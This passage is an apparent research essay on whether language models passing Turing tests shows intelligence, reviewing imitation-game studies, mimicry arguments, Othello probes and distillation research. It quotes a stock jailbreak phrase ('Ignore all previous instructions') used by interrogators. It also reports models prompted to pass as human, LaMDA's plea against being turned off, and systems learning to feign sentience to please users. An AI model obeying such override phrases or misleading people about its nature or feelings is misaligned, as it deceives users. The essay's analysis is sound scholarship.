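The computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that Turing was right even if language models aren't intelligent, because whether we consider a machine intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. For his purposes, the fact that people are easily persuaded isn't a flaw in the test, because the test partly measures how readily they are persuaded. But someone deciding whether to rely on a machine's advice needs to know what it can do, and other people's belief in its intelligence is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

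## What language models did when they passed

In March 2025, two cognitive scientists from the University of California San Diego announced in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) that language models had passed the three-player game by the 50% standard. Those games lasted five minutes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the finished study published in PNAS in May 2026, added fifteen-minute games. Jones and Bergen also recorded what the interrogators asked and why they chose as they did, which gives some idea of what a machine has to be good at to pass.

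### The five-minute games

The players were 126 psychology students from San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator wrote to both witnesses at once on a split screen, in messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which witness was human.

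The four machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama-3.1-405B from Meta, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama played some games with a basic prompt and others with a persona prompt, while GPT-4o had only the basic prompt. The basic prompt introduced the task as a Turing test, explained the game and the interface, and instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also summarised news from after the model's training ended. The persona prompt added a character for the model to play, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang.

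Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the machine as the human this often:

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human more often than they did the human witnesses, by a margin that chance could not easily explain. They also identified ELIZA as the machine significantly more often than chance would predict, so they weren't just guessing.

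Llama's pass is less secure. Among students, it won 49 of 108 games, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it isn't significantly below 50%, but unlike GPT-4.5's result, it is also compatible with a true win rate of 40%.

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can beat people at seeming human because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of what people and AIs are like. A machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person who is formal or dull. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

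### What the interrogators asked

The median conversation had eight messages, or about four from each side. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested its awareness of its situation, such as the weather or the look of the screen, in 13%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (One game could include several of these.)

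Dennett's defence of the test relies on an interrogator who asks about all sorts of subjects. The interrogators in San Diego were free to do that, but most of them chatted, which kept the games fairly narrow. GPT-4.5's success is therefore only weak evidence that it would have passed under the questioning Dennett had in mind.

Four questions are also so few that, by Shieber's formula, a machine without a general capacity for conversation could have up to a 78% chance of answering them all sensibly by luck. The 254 games that GPT-4.5 played with the persona contain about a thousand messages from interrogators in total. That would be plenty if the messages were a random sample of what people could ask, but most were variations on "what have you been up to today?"

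The most accurate interrogators wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as the well-known "Ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried either, and Jones and Bergen can't say whether these methods work or whether good interrogators happened to choose them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love, for example, which may make it easy for them to imitate someone who has been.

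The interrogators' reasons for their verdicts also had little to do with intelligence in the usual sense. They mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typing error, in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many said they just had a feeling. The earlier two-player study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, also found that style and social or emotional qualities mattered more than traditional intelligence.

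One of the interrogators' most accurate reasons for a verdict was that the witness didn't know something "that any AI should know". An intelligent machine that answers every question well is therefore at a disadvantage, as Turing expected. The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* quotes a newspaper's explanation that the persona prompts worked partly because they led the models to make human mistakes.

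Students were better interrogators than online workers. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, while the online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the students did better with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions doesn't explain much of the gap. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could rely on knowledge they shared with the human witness, such as the latest slang or places to have lunch on campus. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in more than two-thirds of games.

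Knowing about language models didn't consistently help interrogators, and neither did using chatbots often. This is some reason to doubt that familiarity alone will make people better at the game. The finding is weaker evidence about expert interrogators, because Jones and Bergen didn't recruit any and offered no reward for a correct verdict.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is arguably too short, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games with 205 online workers. Each game lasted fifteen minutes, and nobody could stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages instead of eight. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona.

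Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed again by the 50% standard, though GPT-5 was only marginally better than chance. Both the model and the length of the game changed between GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-5's 59%, so the drop can't be attributed to the longer game.

Llama and ELIZA played at both lengths, so they make a better comparison. Among online workers, the only group that played the longer game, Llama fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Llama's overall figure is 56% in both experiments, but the first is an average that includes students. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest that ten more minutes helped the interrogators slightly, though not enough to expose Llama.

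Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting one or several hours might be more exacting, and an hour might be enough to expose the model. But in the fifteen-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, so more of the same conversation may not help much. A determined interrogator could use the hour to follow up on answers and return to earlier ones, though few of the San Diego interrogators seem to have been that determined.

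### The machine that interrogators caught 36 times out of 37

Temtsin and colleagues argue that earlier studies that claimed a pass had not followed Turing's instructions faithfully. Besides the man-and-woman games at the University of Canterbury that supplied the 57% figure, they ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, with no time limit. The interrogators correctly identified the model in 36 of them. One sentence in the results section of the paper's August 2026 version swaps the figures for the two kinds of game.

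Interrogators in the man-and-woman games had done no better than guessing, so people at the university were not unusually good at detecting each other's deception. Nearly all of them could still recognise this machine.

The two teams reached very different results:

| | Jones and Bergen, first games | Jones and Bergen, longer games | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5 with persona | GPT-5 with persona | GPT-4-Turbo |
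| Model released | February 2025 | August 2025 | November 2023 |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | None |
| Where | Online, with students and paid workers | Online, with paid workers | A university in New Zealand |
| Games | 254 | 150 | 37 |
| Machine chosen as human | 73% | 59% | 3% |

The small number of games in Canterbury can't account for the difference. One win in 37 is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 14%, still far below 59%.

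GPT-4-Turbo was the oldest of these models, and its age is an obvious possible explanation for its result. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators in three-player tests of older language models identified the machine more than 90% of the time. But age is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the two-player study, GPT-4, a slightly earlier model, passed as human in 54% of five-minute games when it had a persona. This shows that a model of that generation could write convincingly enough for a short chat. GPT-4 might still have done badly in Canterbury, because the two-player game is easier for a machine when the interrogator has no real person to compare it with.

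The prompt may also explain the difference in results, since GPT-4.5 also lost most of its games when it had no persona, and each team wrote its own instructions. The time limit may have mattered too. The extra ten minutes in San Diego seem to have lowered Llama's score by about nine points at most, but this doesn't show what would happen if interrogators could continue until they were satisfied. The participants and the setting also differed. Someone playing a long game at a university may take it more seriously than someone paid to play eight short ones online.

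All of these factors changed at once, so the two studies can't show which ones mattered. Finding out would require changing one at a time, for example by having the Canterbury interrogators question GPT-5 with its persona, or by limiting a game with GPT-4-Turbo to five minutes.

### Judges who only read

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) was a much larger study that varied the judges. It collected answers from people and machines on six tasks, three with language and three with images. Other people then judged whether a single answer came from a human or a machine. The study grew over several years, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in October 2026 with 72,191 of these "Turing-like" tests.

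In an earlier version, with 25,650 tests, the human judges did only slightly better than guessing. When they read conversations, they recognised people as people 66% of the time and machines as machines 47% of the time, an average of about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was also 57% for picture captions, and it was 53% for word associations. Judges called an older chatbot, Blenderbot, human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine, but they called people human only 64% of the time when those people talked to each other.

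Zhang and colleagues then let people ask the questions. In a mobile app, a judge put up to 20 questions to a human and to GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had to say which was which. The judges were right every time. The team thinks the difference may lie in the questions. The judges in the app chose their own topics and were trying to catch the machine, whereas the conversations in the first experiment were friendly exchanges about films and sport between players who weren't trying to expose each other. The model was also different from most of those in the first experiment, so this isn't a clean comparison either. Still, the gap between 57% and 100% is large, and Turing would have expected its direction, because his interrogator can ask questions and a judge who only reads a transcript can't.

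The study also used ten AI judges, fairly simple machine-learning programs that Zhang and colleagues had trained to tell human answers from machine answers. These programs did much better than the human judges. The machines' answers therefore still differed from people's in ways that a program could detect and most readers missed, so whether a machine passes depends partly on how well the judges can spot such differences.

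Not every AI makes a good judge. Inc. Russia reports on an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven chatbots, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acted as interrogators. Each could ask up to ten questions and knew that the witnesses might lie. The witnesses were 20 volunteers and the same seven chatbots. The chatbot witnesses played once with a brief instruction to behave like a human and once with a detailed character, a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and sometimes makes typing errors. The interrogators identified the machine in three of the 98 games with a chatbot witness. On average, they judged machines human more often than they judged real people human.

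The chatbot judges caught three machines in 49 games with the brief instruction and none in 49 with the detailed character. Overly neat, structured answers gave the three away. The detailed character shortened answers to an average of 39 words, against 38 for people. The difference in catches is too small to prove that the character helped, though it fits the San Diego result. Zhang and colleagues' judges were programs that had learned from examples labelled "human" and "machine", whereas the chatbots presumably relied on general expectations about how people write, much as human interrogators do, and a persona is designed to meet those expectations.

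Zhang and colleagues also found that a machine's success at imitating people had very little to do with its scores on standard performance measures for the same kinds of task. If imitation were a good general sign of ability, the two should rise together. The result isn't decisive, because the tasks were narrow and standard scores have their own faults, but it supports the critics who say that the game measures likeness to people.

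### What it means that a prompt doubled the score

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the basic prompt and 73% with a prompt telling it to act like a shy teenager. If intelligence belongs to the model, the change of prompt didn't make GPT-4.5 more intelligent, so the win rate must depend on something besides intelligence.

A score on almost any test depends on whether someone uses an ability as well as on whether they have it, which is why Block preferred to speak of capacities. GPT-4.5 could presumably write slang just as well without the persona, but it didn't do so often enough, or in the right way, to convince people. On this view, the 73% it scored with the persona is a better estimate of what it could do than the 36% it scored without it.

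But the basic prompt had already told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, without explaining how. Bergen told reporters that the models "have the ability to appear humanlike", but perhaps less ability to work out what that would take. Jones and Bergen also call this failure significant. Working out what a suspicious stranger expects of a person in a five-minute chat takes some social intelligence, and the researchers did a good part of that work themselves by trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and keeping the combinations that did best.

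They then tested those combinations on new players, so a lucky run in the exploratory study can't have inflated the final scores. But they had still searched for whatever wins this particular game. In terms of the Goodhart argument, choosing the prompt this way raises test-specific skill without changing the model's capacity.

Jones and Bergen give several reasons for counting the result as a pass anyway. Every AI system needs instructions, and ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into the model so that it needed no prompt, and they don't think this would change the conclusion. In the preprint, Jones and Bergen add that being so easy to prompt is part of what makes these models flexible, which would make following a persona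 an ability in itself.

The persona prompt only described a character, and GPT-4.5 had to turn that description into replies to questions it hadn't been shown in advance. Eugene Goostman's programmers, by contrast, had to build their teenager's conversation themselves. The prompt helped GPT-4.5 in the way that clearer instructions can help a new employee. If she is told only to "be professional", she may do badly, then do much better once someone explains what the company means by it. The explanation doesn't make her more intelligent, but a less capable person might not have been able to use it.

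The scores give this reply some support. Without the persona, Llama and GPT-4.5 did about equally well, at 38% and 36%. The persona raised Llama's score by 18 points and GPT-4.5's by 37. If the prompt disguised every model equally well, the gains should have been similar. GPT-4.5 evidently made better use of the description, though we can't tell from the scores whether it understood people better or was just better at using slang.

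The persona also made the task easier, as Goostman's did. Nobody expects a shy 19-year-old to write long answers or know much about opera. Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people. A pass is therefore evidence about a model and its prompt together. To support a claim about the model alone, researchers would need to test it with several personas, including some who would be expected to know a lot.

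### Why ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o

ELIZA, a set of keyword rules, won 23% of its games, while GPT-4o, which can write working computer programs and explain a legal contract, won 21%. A test that gives them nearly the same score seems unable to detect even a very large difference in intelligence.

The interrogators' comments suggest that the two machines got similar scores for different reasons. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One thought the witness was sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA's habit of answering a question with a question is irritating, and by 2025 people expected chatbots to be helpful. It still lost most of its games because it couldn't hold a conversation. Without a persona, GPT-4o probably sounded like the polite assistant that many interrogators already knew, which may be why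 it lost most of its games too.

GPT-4o's low score of 21% also depended on its prompt. In the two-player study, people judged it to be human 77% of the time when it had a persona. That game was easier for the model, but GPT-4o could probably have scored above 21% in the harder one too.

The comparison is therefore strong evidence that we can infer little about intelligence from a *low* score, which defenders of the test have always accepted. ELIZA would damage their position only by passing, and whether it passes depends on the pass mark. At a win rate of 23%, its chance of winning at least half of 100 games is less than one in ten million. But if the pass mark is Turing's forecast of 30%, this program from the 1960s should pass fairly often. It won 27% of its games against online workers, and at that rate it would reach 30% in about 44% of events with 30 games each.

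For the same reason, a single game is weak evidence. GPT-4.5 with its persona won about three times as often as ELIZA, so one win by an unknown machine only about triples the odds that it is something like GPT-4.5 rather than something like ELIZA.

### Whether style alone could win

Jones and Bergen argue that a superficial fault can lose a game, but that GPT-4.5 couldn't have passed on slang and typing errors alone, even though interrogators paid so much attention to style. In the three-player game, the machine is always up against a real person, and to pass it has to seem more human than that person about half the time.

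This is partly right. If both witnesses write casually, the interrogator has to tell them apart by something else. ELIZA's results show that a witness who can't follow the conversation usually loses. GPT-4.5 needed to hold a coherent conversation as well as write in the right style, and its poor results without the persona show that coherence alone wasn't enough.

But the argument assumes that the human witnesses also have the right style, and many may not. The online workers were 39 years old on average. An interrogator who expects real people online to be terse and slangy could choose a machine that exaggerates those habits over a 50-year-old who writes in full sentences. A machine could then win on style alone, as long as the conversation was short and simple enough for it not to give itself away. Jones and Bergen nearly concede this when they say that the test measures how well a witness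 matches the interrogator's idea of a person.

An experiment could settle how much style contributes. ELIZA has neither the style nor the coherence, GPT-4.5 without the persona has mainly the coherence, and GPT-4.5 with the persona has both. The experiment would add a witness with the style and very little else, such as a simple rule-based program that writes short lower-case messages, makes typing errors and deflects hard questions. Jones and Bergen's reply would look sound if the program won 25% of its games, but if it won 45%, most of what GPT-4.5 did in those five minutes could be explained without intelligence.

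## Whether learning to imitate people produces the capacities imitated

The persona prompt worked because GPT-4.5 had already learned from human writing how a shy 19-year-old might talk. The same writing is full of the jokes, explanations and worries that we take as signs of a mind. Sceptics think a model trained on it can learn to produce these signs without the capacities that produce them in people. Their opponents think a model couldn't produce them in enough different situations without acquiring at least some of those capacities.

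### How predicting the next word reproduces the signs

The first stage of a language model's training, called *pretraining*, is a guessing exercise. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the *loss*:

loss = −average of log P(actual next word, given the words before it)

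If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.2, the loss for that word is about 1.6, using natural logarithms. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the loss to about 0.7. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true or what its author felt.

The witness in Turing's paper gets a sum wrong. A model trained on many copies of the paper lowers its loss by predicting that wrong answer. After most other sums, it lowers its loss by predicting the right answer, because writers usually get their sums right. Similarly, people who write that they are scared of the dentist usually are. The model learns to write the same sentence in similar contexts because people wrote it there, whether or not the model can be scared of anything.

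Eugene Goostman's programmers made their chatbot pose as a teenager to exploit the weaknesses of a contest. Pretraining can copy human traits without anyone choosing them or even having a test in mind. Scott Aaronson got past Goostman's prepared lines by asking about a camel's legs. A pretrained model is harder to expose, because people have written about camels' legs and most other things an interrogator is likely to think of. But pretraining might also make a model much more capable, which writing excuses for a chatbot doesn't do.

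### The gaming problem

In 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked a conversation in which the company's language model LaMDA produced the phrase "a very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine believed LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for violating its data security policies.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the case in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which York University's YFile (2023) also carried. They write about sentience rather than intelligence, and draw on research on animals. Scientists who want to know whether crabs feel pain look for *markers* of it, such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe. Each marker makes pain more probable, though none is conclusive on its own.

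When people say they are afraid, this is good evidence that they feel something. Andrews and Birch argue that the same words from a language model are not good evidence, because its training data contain so much information about which descriptions of feelings people believe. They call this the *gaming problem*. They use "gaming" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean that a non-sentient system uses human-generated data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is sentient, whether or not anyone intends to deceive them.

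Looking for more surprising behaviour doesn't solve the problem of telling sentience from imitation. One essay describes a hypothetical model that is asked for a soldering iron advertisement and instead complains that it feels anxious and miserable because nobody treats it as a person. A user might find this disturbing, but the essay will itself become training data, so a later model could be copying the complaint. A system that isn't sentient could also learn to seem so if its objective is to maximise user satisfaction, because people may be happier with a chatbot they believe has feelings.

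Giving a machine a body doesn't make its imitation of pain evidence that it feels pain. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors. When someone presses on it, it registers the pressure and makes a pained face modelled on a typical human response. An octopus, by contrast, hasn't learned from human data what we find persuasive, so if it shows many different markers of pain, the best explanation is that it feels pain. Andrews and Birch would also take these markers seriously in a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain.

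They even say that a marker open to gaming offers no evidence at all. This is true only if the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that a non-sentient model would be just as likely as a sentient one to produce the marker. That is plausible for LaMDA's plea, since training on the same text would push both towards the same words. Their definition of gaming is slightly awkward because it covers only non-sentient systems, so we can't establish that a system is gaming without already knowing that it isn't sentient. But the argument requires only that a non-sentient model trained on human text could produce such a plea, which is hard to deny.

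### The mimicry argument

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober (2026) offer a more general account of why imitation spoils evidence. They begin with animals. In a standard example, the viceroy butterfly evolved to look like the toxic monarch, which protects it because predators avoid monarchs. The monarch is the original, the viceroy is the mimic and the predator is the receiver. The original's appearance normally indicates a further feature, in this case toxicity. The mimic's similar appearance is best explained by how receivers respond to the resemblance, rather than by the mimic having that feature.

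Copying is mimicry in this sense only if it is meant to get a reaction from someone. If you follow someone's route over stepping stones to keep your feet dry, you are imitating them but not mimicking them. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic. Its designer chose the sound because children hear it as a greeting, so the sound is no reason to think that the toy intends to greet anyone.

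Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that a mimic's outward features aren't normally enough to infer that it has the further feature they indicate in the thing it mimics. Many AI systems mimic features that suggest consciousness in people, so we can't infer from those features alone that the systems are conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't conclude that the systems are *not* conscious. Similarly, a viceroy butterfly might be toxic to some predators, but we would need evidence other than its wings.

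They count language models as mimics mainly because pretraining rewards only similarity to human text. ChatGPT answers that the capital of California is Sacramento because people have written this. If the texts had been different, its answer would have been different, even if the world were the same. Children also copy adults when they learn to talk, but a child normally repeats a new word for an object because she has understood what the word refers to.

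The point about Sacramento also applies to most people who have never been to California. They know the state's capital only from what others have said or written, and they would get it wrong if all their sources did. Presumably they differ from a mere mimic because they use those sources to form a belief about a place. Whether a language model does anything similar depends on what it has learned, which we can't tell just from knowing that its training rewarded similarity to text.

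Whether pretraining involves a receiver is also debatable, since readers' reactions don't appear in the loss. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply, in effect, that developers match the outputs to human text so that people can use and interpret them. They also accept that later training can make a model less of a pure mimic, because developers may reward it for correct answers or for achieving goals. They say the argument will no longer apply if developers someday train models primarily through direct engagement with the world.

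*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that anyone who suspends judgement about whether a perfect mimic is conscious should do the same for other people, much as Turing argued against Jefferson. But how a behaviour came about can also be evidence. Schwitzgebel and Pober would presume that a sophisticated alien is conscious, but would not presume this of an equally sophisticated robot modelled on humans, because the robot's origin gives another explanation for its behaviour. Most human behaviour isn't mimicry either; babies, for example, cry without having learned which cries convince adults.

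### From consciousness to intelligence

These arguments are about sentience and consciousness, so someone could accept both and still think that language models are intelligent. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that AI might match or surpass people in the overall sophistication of its behaviour.

How far these arguments apply to intelligence depends on how much of intelligence consists in performance. A robot that grimaces perfectly may feel no pain, but a machine that writes a correct proof of a new theorem has proved the theorem, even if it learned to write proofs by imitation. John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anyone wet. A simulated calculator, however, gives real answers. Solving problems seems to be at least part of intelligence, which makes intelligence more like calculating than like a storm. Block would still want to know how the machine arrived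 at its solutions, but he would find it harder to dismiss them as mere show.

The arguments do apply to things that people treat as signs of intelligence but that aren't intelligent performances. A model can copy a confident tone, technical vocabulary and phrases such as "let me check that" from text, just as LaMDA could copy a plea not to be switched off. It can also copy the answer to a question that thousands of people have already answered online. Solving an unfamiliar problem is much better evidence of intelligence, because there is no answer to copy. Most of the San Diego interrogators relied on style and small talk, the kind of evidence that these arguments weaken most.

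### Why imitation might require the structure behind the behaviour

Addition shows how imitation could produce a capacity. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs to add. A model could memorise the sums in its training text, but it would have to guess the rest. A procedure for adding columns and carrying digits would take far less storage and work for every pair. If the sums in the text are varied enough and the model has limited storage, learning the procedure should reduce the loss more than memorising sums.

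The general argument is that the most efficient way to imitate behaviour across many varied situations is to learn the structure that produces it. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept a version of this argument. They say the obvious way for an organism to keep acting as if it has a long-term memory is to have one, which is why nothing like the lookup machine could evolve. They also think a mimic could fool a god-like receiver only by acquiring the feature it imitates. But most receivers are "far from god-like", and a mimic only has to be good enough to fool the receivers it meets.

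Pretraining is more demanding than a conversation with a polite judge, because it compares the model's guesses with billions of actual words. But rare situations contribute little to the average loss. Once a model has a rule of thumb that works 99% of the time, learning the exact rule would reduce the loss only a little, so training might produce a patchwork of rules of thumb. The argument also doesn't apply to isolated facts, such as the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu), which nobody could work out from structure.

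The argument from economy is much better support for intelligence than for sentience. To predict a strong chess player's moves in new positions, a model needs to be able to find strong moves, which is a large part of being good at chess. To predict what a frightened person will say, a model may need to represent what frightens people and how fear affects them, but this doesn't necessarily involve feeling fear. A novelist can do the same without being frightened.

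### Looking for the board inside a model

Researchers have used the board game Othello to test whether training on text-like sequences produces such structure. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses in a straight line, so one move can change many squares. A player has to know the current state of the board to know which moves are legal.

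In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves without telling it the rules or that the game had a board. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. They also trained a version on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. This version still almost never predicted an illegal move in games that began with that move.

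They then trained a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal activity during a game. It was nearly always right. This alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, so the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different board. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board.

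The original probe had to be fairly complex, which left some doubt about how much of the board it was working out itself rather than reading from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simpler probe, a weighted sum of the same model's internal values, can recover the board if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white.

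A later study, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), tested whether the result held for seven other models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, trained on championship and synthetic games. The models learned very similar board features, and the study reports up to 99% accuracy in matching internal features to the board without labelled examples. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one small model. Similar features could still play different roles in different models, so the earlier interventions remain better evidence that a model *uses* its representation of the board.

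Othello is also much simpler than the world people write about, and its rules are exact. The original experiments mostly used games of random legal moves, so the model learned which moves were legal, but predicting them didn't require learning how to win. Imitation produced the capacity that the training games required, which isn't what we would normally call being good at Othello.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

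Researchers can also train one language model to imitate another and test what it gains. Companies and academics had begun training such models by early 2023, and some claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT with much smaller models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of imitation data. Most of this data was ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of questions, which users had shared online.

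About 70 crowd workers compared the results with ChatGPT's answers to 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models were no better than before and sometimes worse. These were their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

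| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation mainly changed the models' style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time when it answered the same question again. When asked how one learning algorithm improved on another, an imitation model gave a confident but completely wrong answer in a format much like ChatGPT's. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

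The last column of the table shows that imitation could also improve accuracy. With 6,000 examples similar to the test questions, the larger model gained 7 of the 11 points separating its original score from ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of imitation training mostly draws out knowledge a model already has, and that starting with a better model helps much more than adding imitation data. Their result is weak evidence about pretraining, because pretraining uses roughly a thousand times more text, but it strongly suggests that a model can acquire a persuasive style much faster than the knowledge that usually goes with it.

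Later work had more success using imitation to teach reasoning. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1 largely by rewarding correct answers, then trained smaller models on R1's written-out reasoning, a method known as *reasoning distillation*. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that two of these smaller models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. Training a small model on R1's reasoning also worked better than giving it the same reward-based training directly. The two models were larger than those in the 2023 experiment and could imitate the steps leading to an answer as well as the finished reply.

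Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, call distillation the "standard recipe" for capable small models, but found that training on written reasoning isn't always worth the extra computing. They had one teacher answer the same prompts with and without written reasoning, then trained students of five sizes on each kind of answer. For the same amount of computing, training on ordinary answers was the best or nearly the best option in most cases. Reasoning reached that level only on open-ended tasks and with students of at least 7 billion parameters, so the student's size still matters, as it did in 2023.

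Distillation also transfers style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student's use of logical connectives and human-sounding expressions closely resembled R1's. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) says a teacher's reasoning can add new basic steps to a student's repertoire, but warns that small, carefully chosen sets of examples may not help with problems in other fields.

A student model's high score on a familiar kind of test could come from what it learned from its teacher or from abilities it already had. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tried to separate the two by tracing where individual sentences came from. They gave three distilled models new problems from a mathematics competition and a set of hard science questions. For each sentence in the answers, they calculated the geometric mean of the token probabilities given by the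 teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did.

On average, more than 70% of the sentences at each position either came from the teacher in this sense or were sentences both models could already produce but distillation had made more likely. The students therefore hadn't simply returned to their original behaviour on new problems. In one of the three models, correct answers contained more of the teacher's sentences early on. In the two smaller models, the sentences that distillation had only made more likely were more common in wrong answers, so distillation had apparently also strengthened some unhelpful behaviour.

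This is some evidence that the student learns more from the teacher than memorised answers. But Liu and colleagues measured how probable sentences were, not what happened inside the models, and the link with correct answers is only a correlation. Many of the teacher's early sentences analysed the question or planned the next steps, and a student could learn to state a plan without getting better at planning.

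### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict good imitation wherever the training text has plenty of similar examples, so distinguishing them requires cases the text doesn't cover. A model that has learned to add should get sums right that nobody has written down before, while one that has learned only how correct answers look should stay just as fluent but become less accurate, as the imitation models did in 2023. An interrogator could invent a card game, explain the rules and play a few rounds. Playing well would be better evidence than describing how to play, because the model could have assembled a description from other games.

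It is difficult to know whether a situation is new to a model trained on much of the public internet. The Othello researchers knew because they had chosen every game in the training data. Experiments with small, specially trained models therefore give clearer evidence about what imitation can produce, though applying their results to a commercial chatbot requires a further inference. Failing on an unfamiliar case doesn't prove that a model lacks the capacity, since people who can add also make mistakes with long sums.

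Researchers can learn more by changing a model's internal states than by reading its answers alone. Suppose they find a state that seems to represent who has the key in a story, and change it from Anna to Ben. If the model also changes its answers about who can open the door and who should be asked for help, it is probably using one representation of the situation. If it changes only its answer about who has the key, its answers are more likely to come from separately learned patterns.

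Neither method would settle whether a model is sentient. Researchers might find a state that represents a character's fear, alter it, and see the character's words change in situations nobody has written about. That would be good evidence that the model had learned how fear works, but a novelist can also understand her character's fear without being afraid herself.

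## Whether tests designed to resist tricks have resisted them

Researchers who distrusted the imitation game have tried to design tests that a machine can't pass just by copying human writing. Language models' scores have risen on all the well-known ones, but it is harder to establish whether the ability each test was meant to measure has also improved.

### Pronouns instead of conversation

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. Its supporters pointed out that contests such as the Loebner Prize had rewarded clearly unintelligent programs. They wanted questions with definite answers that did not depend on a judge's opinion. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe what happened next in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the challenge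 with Levesque.

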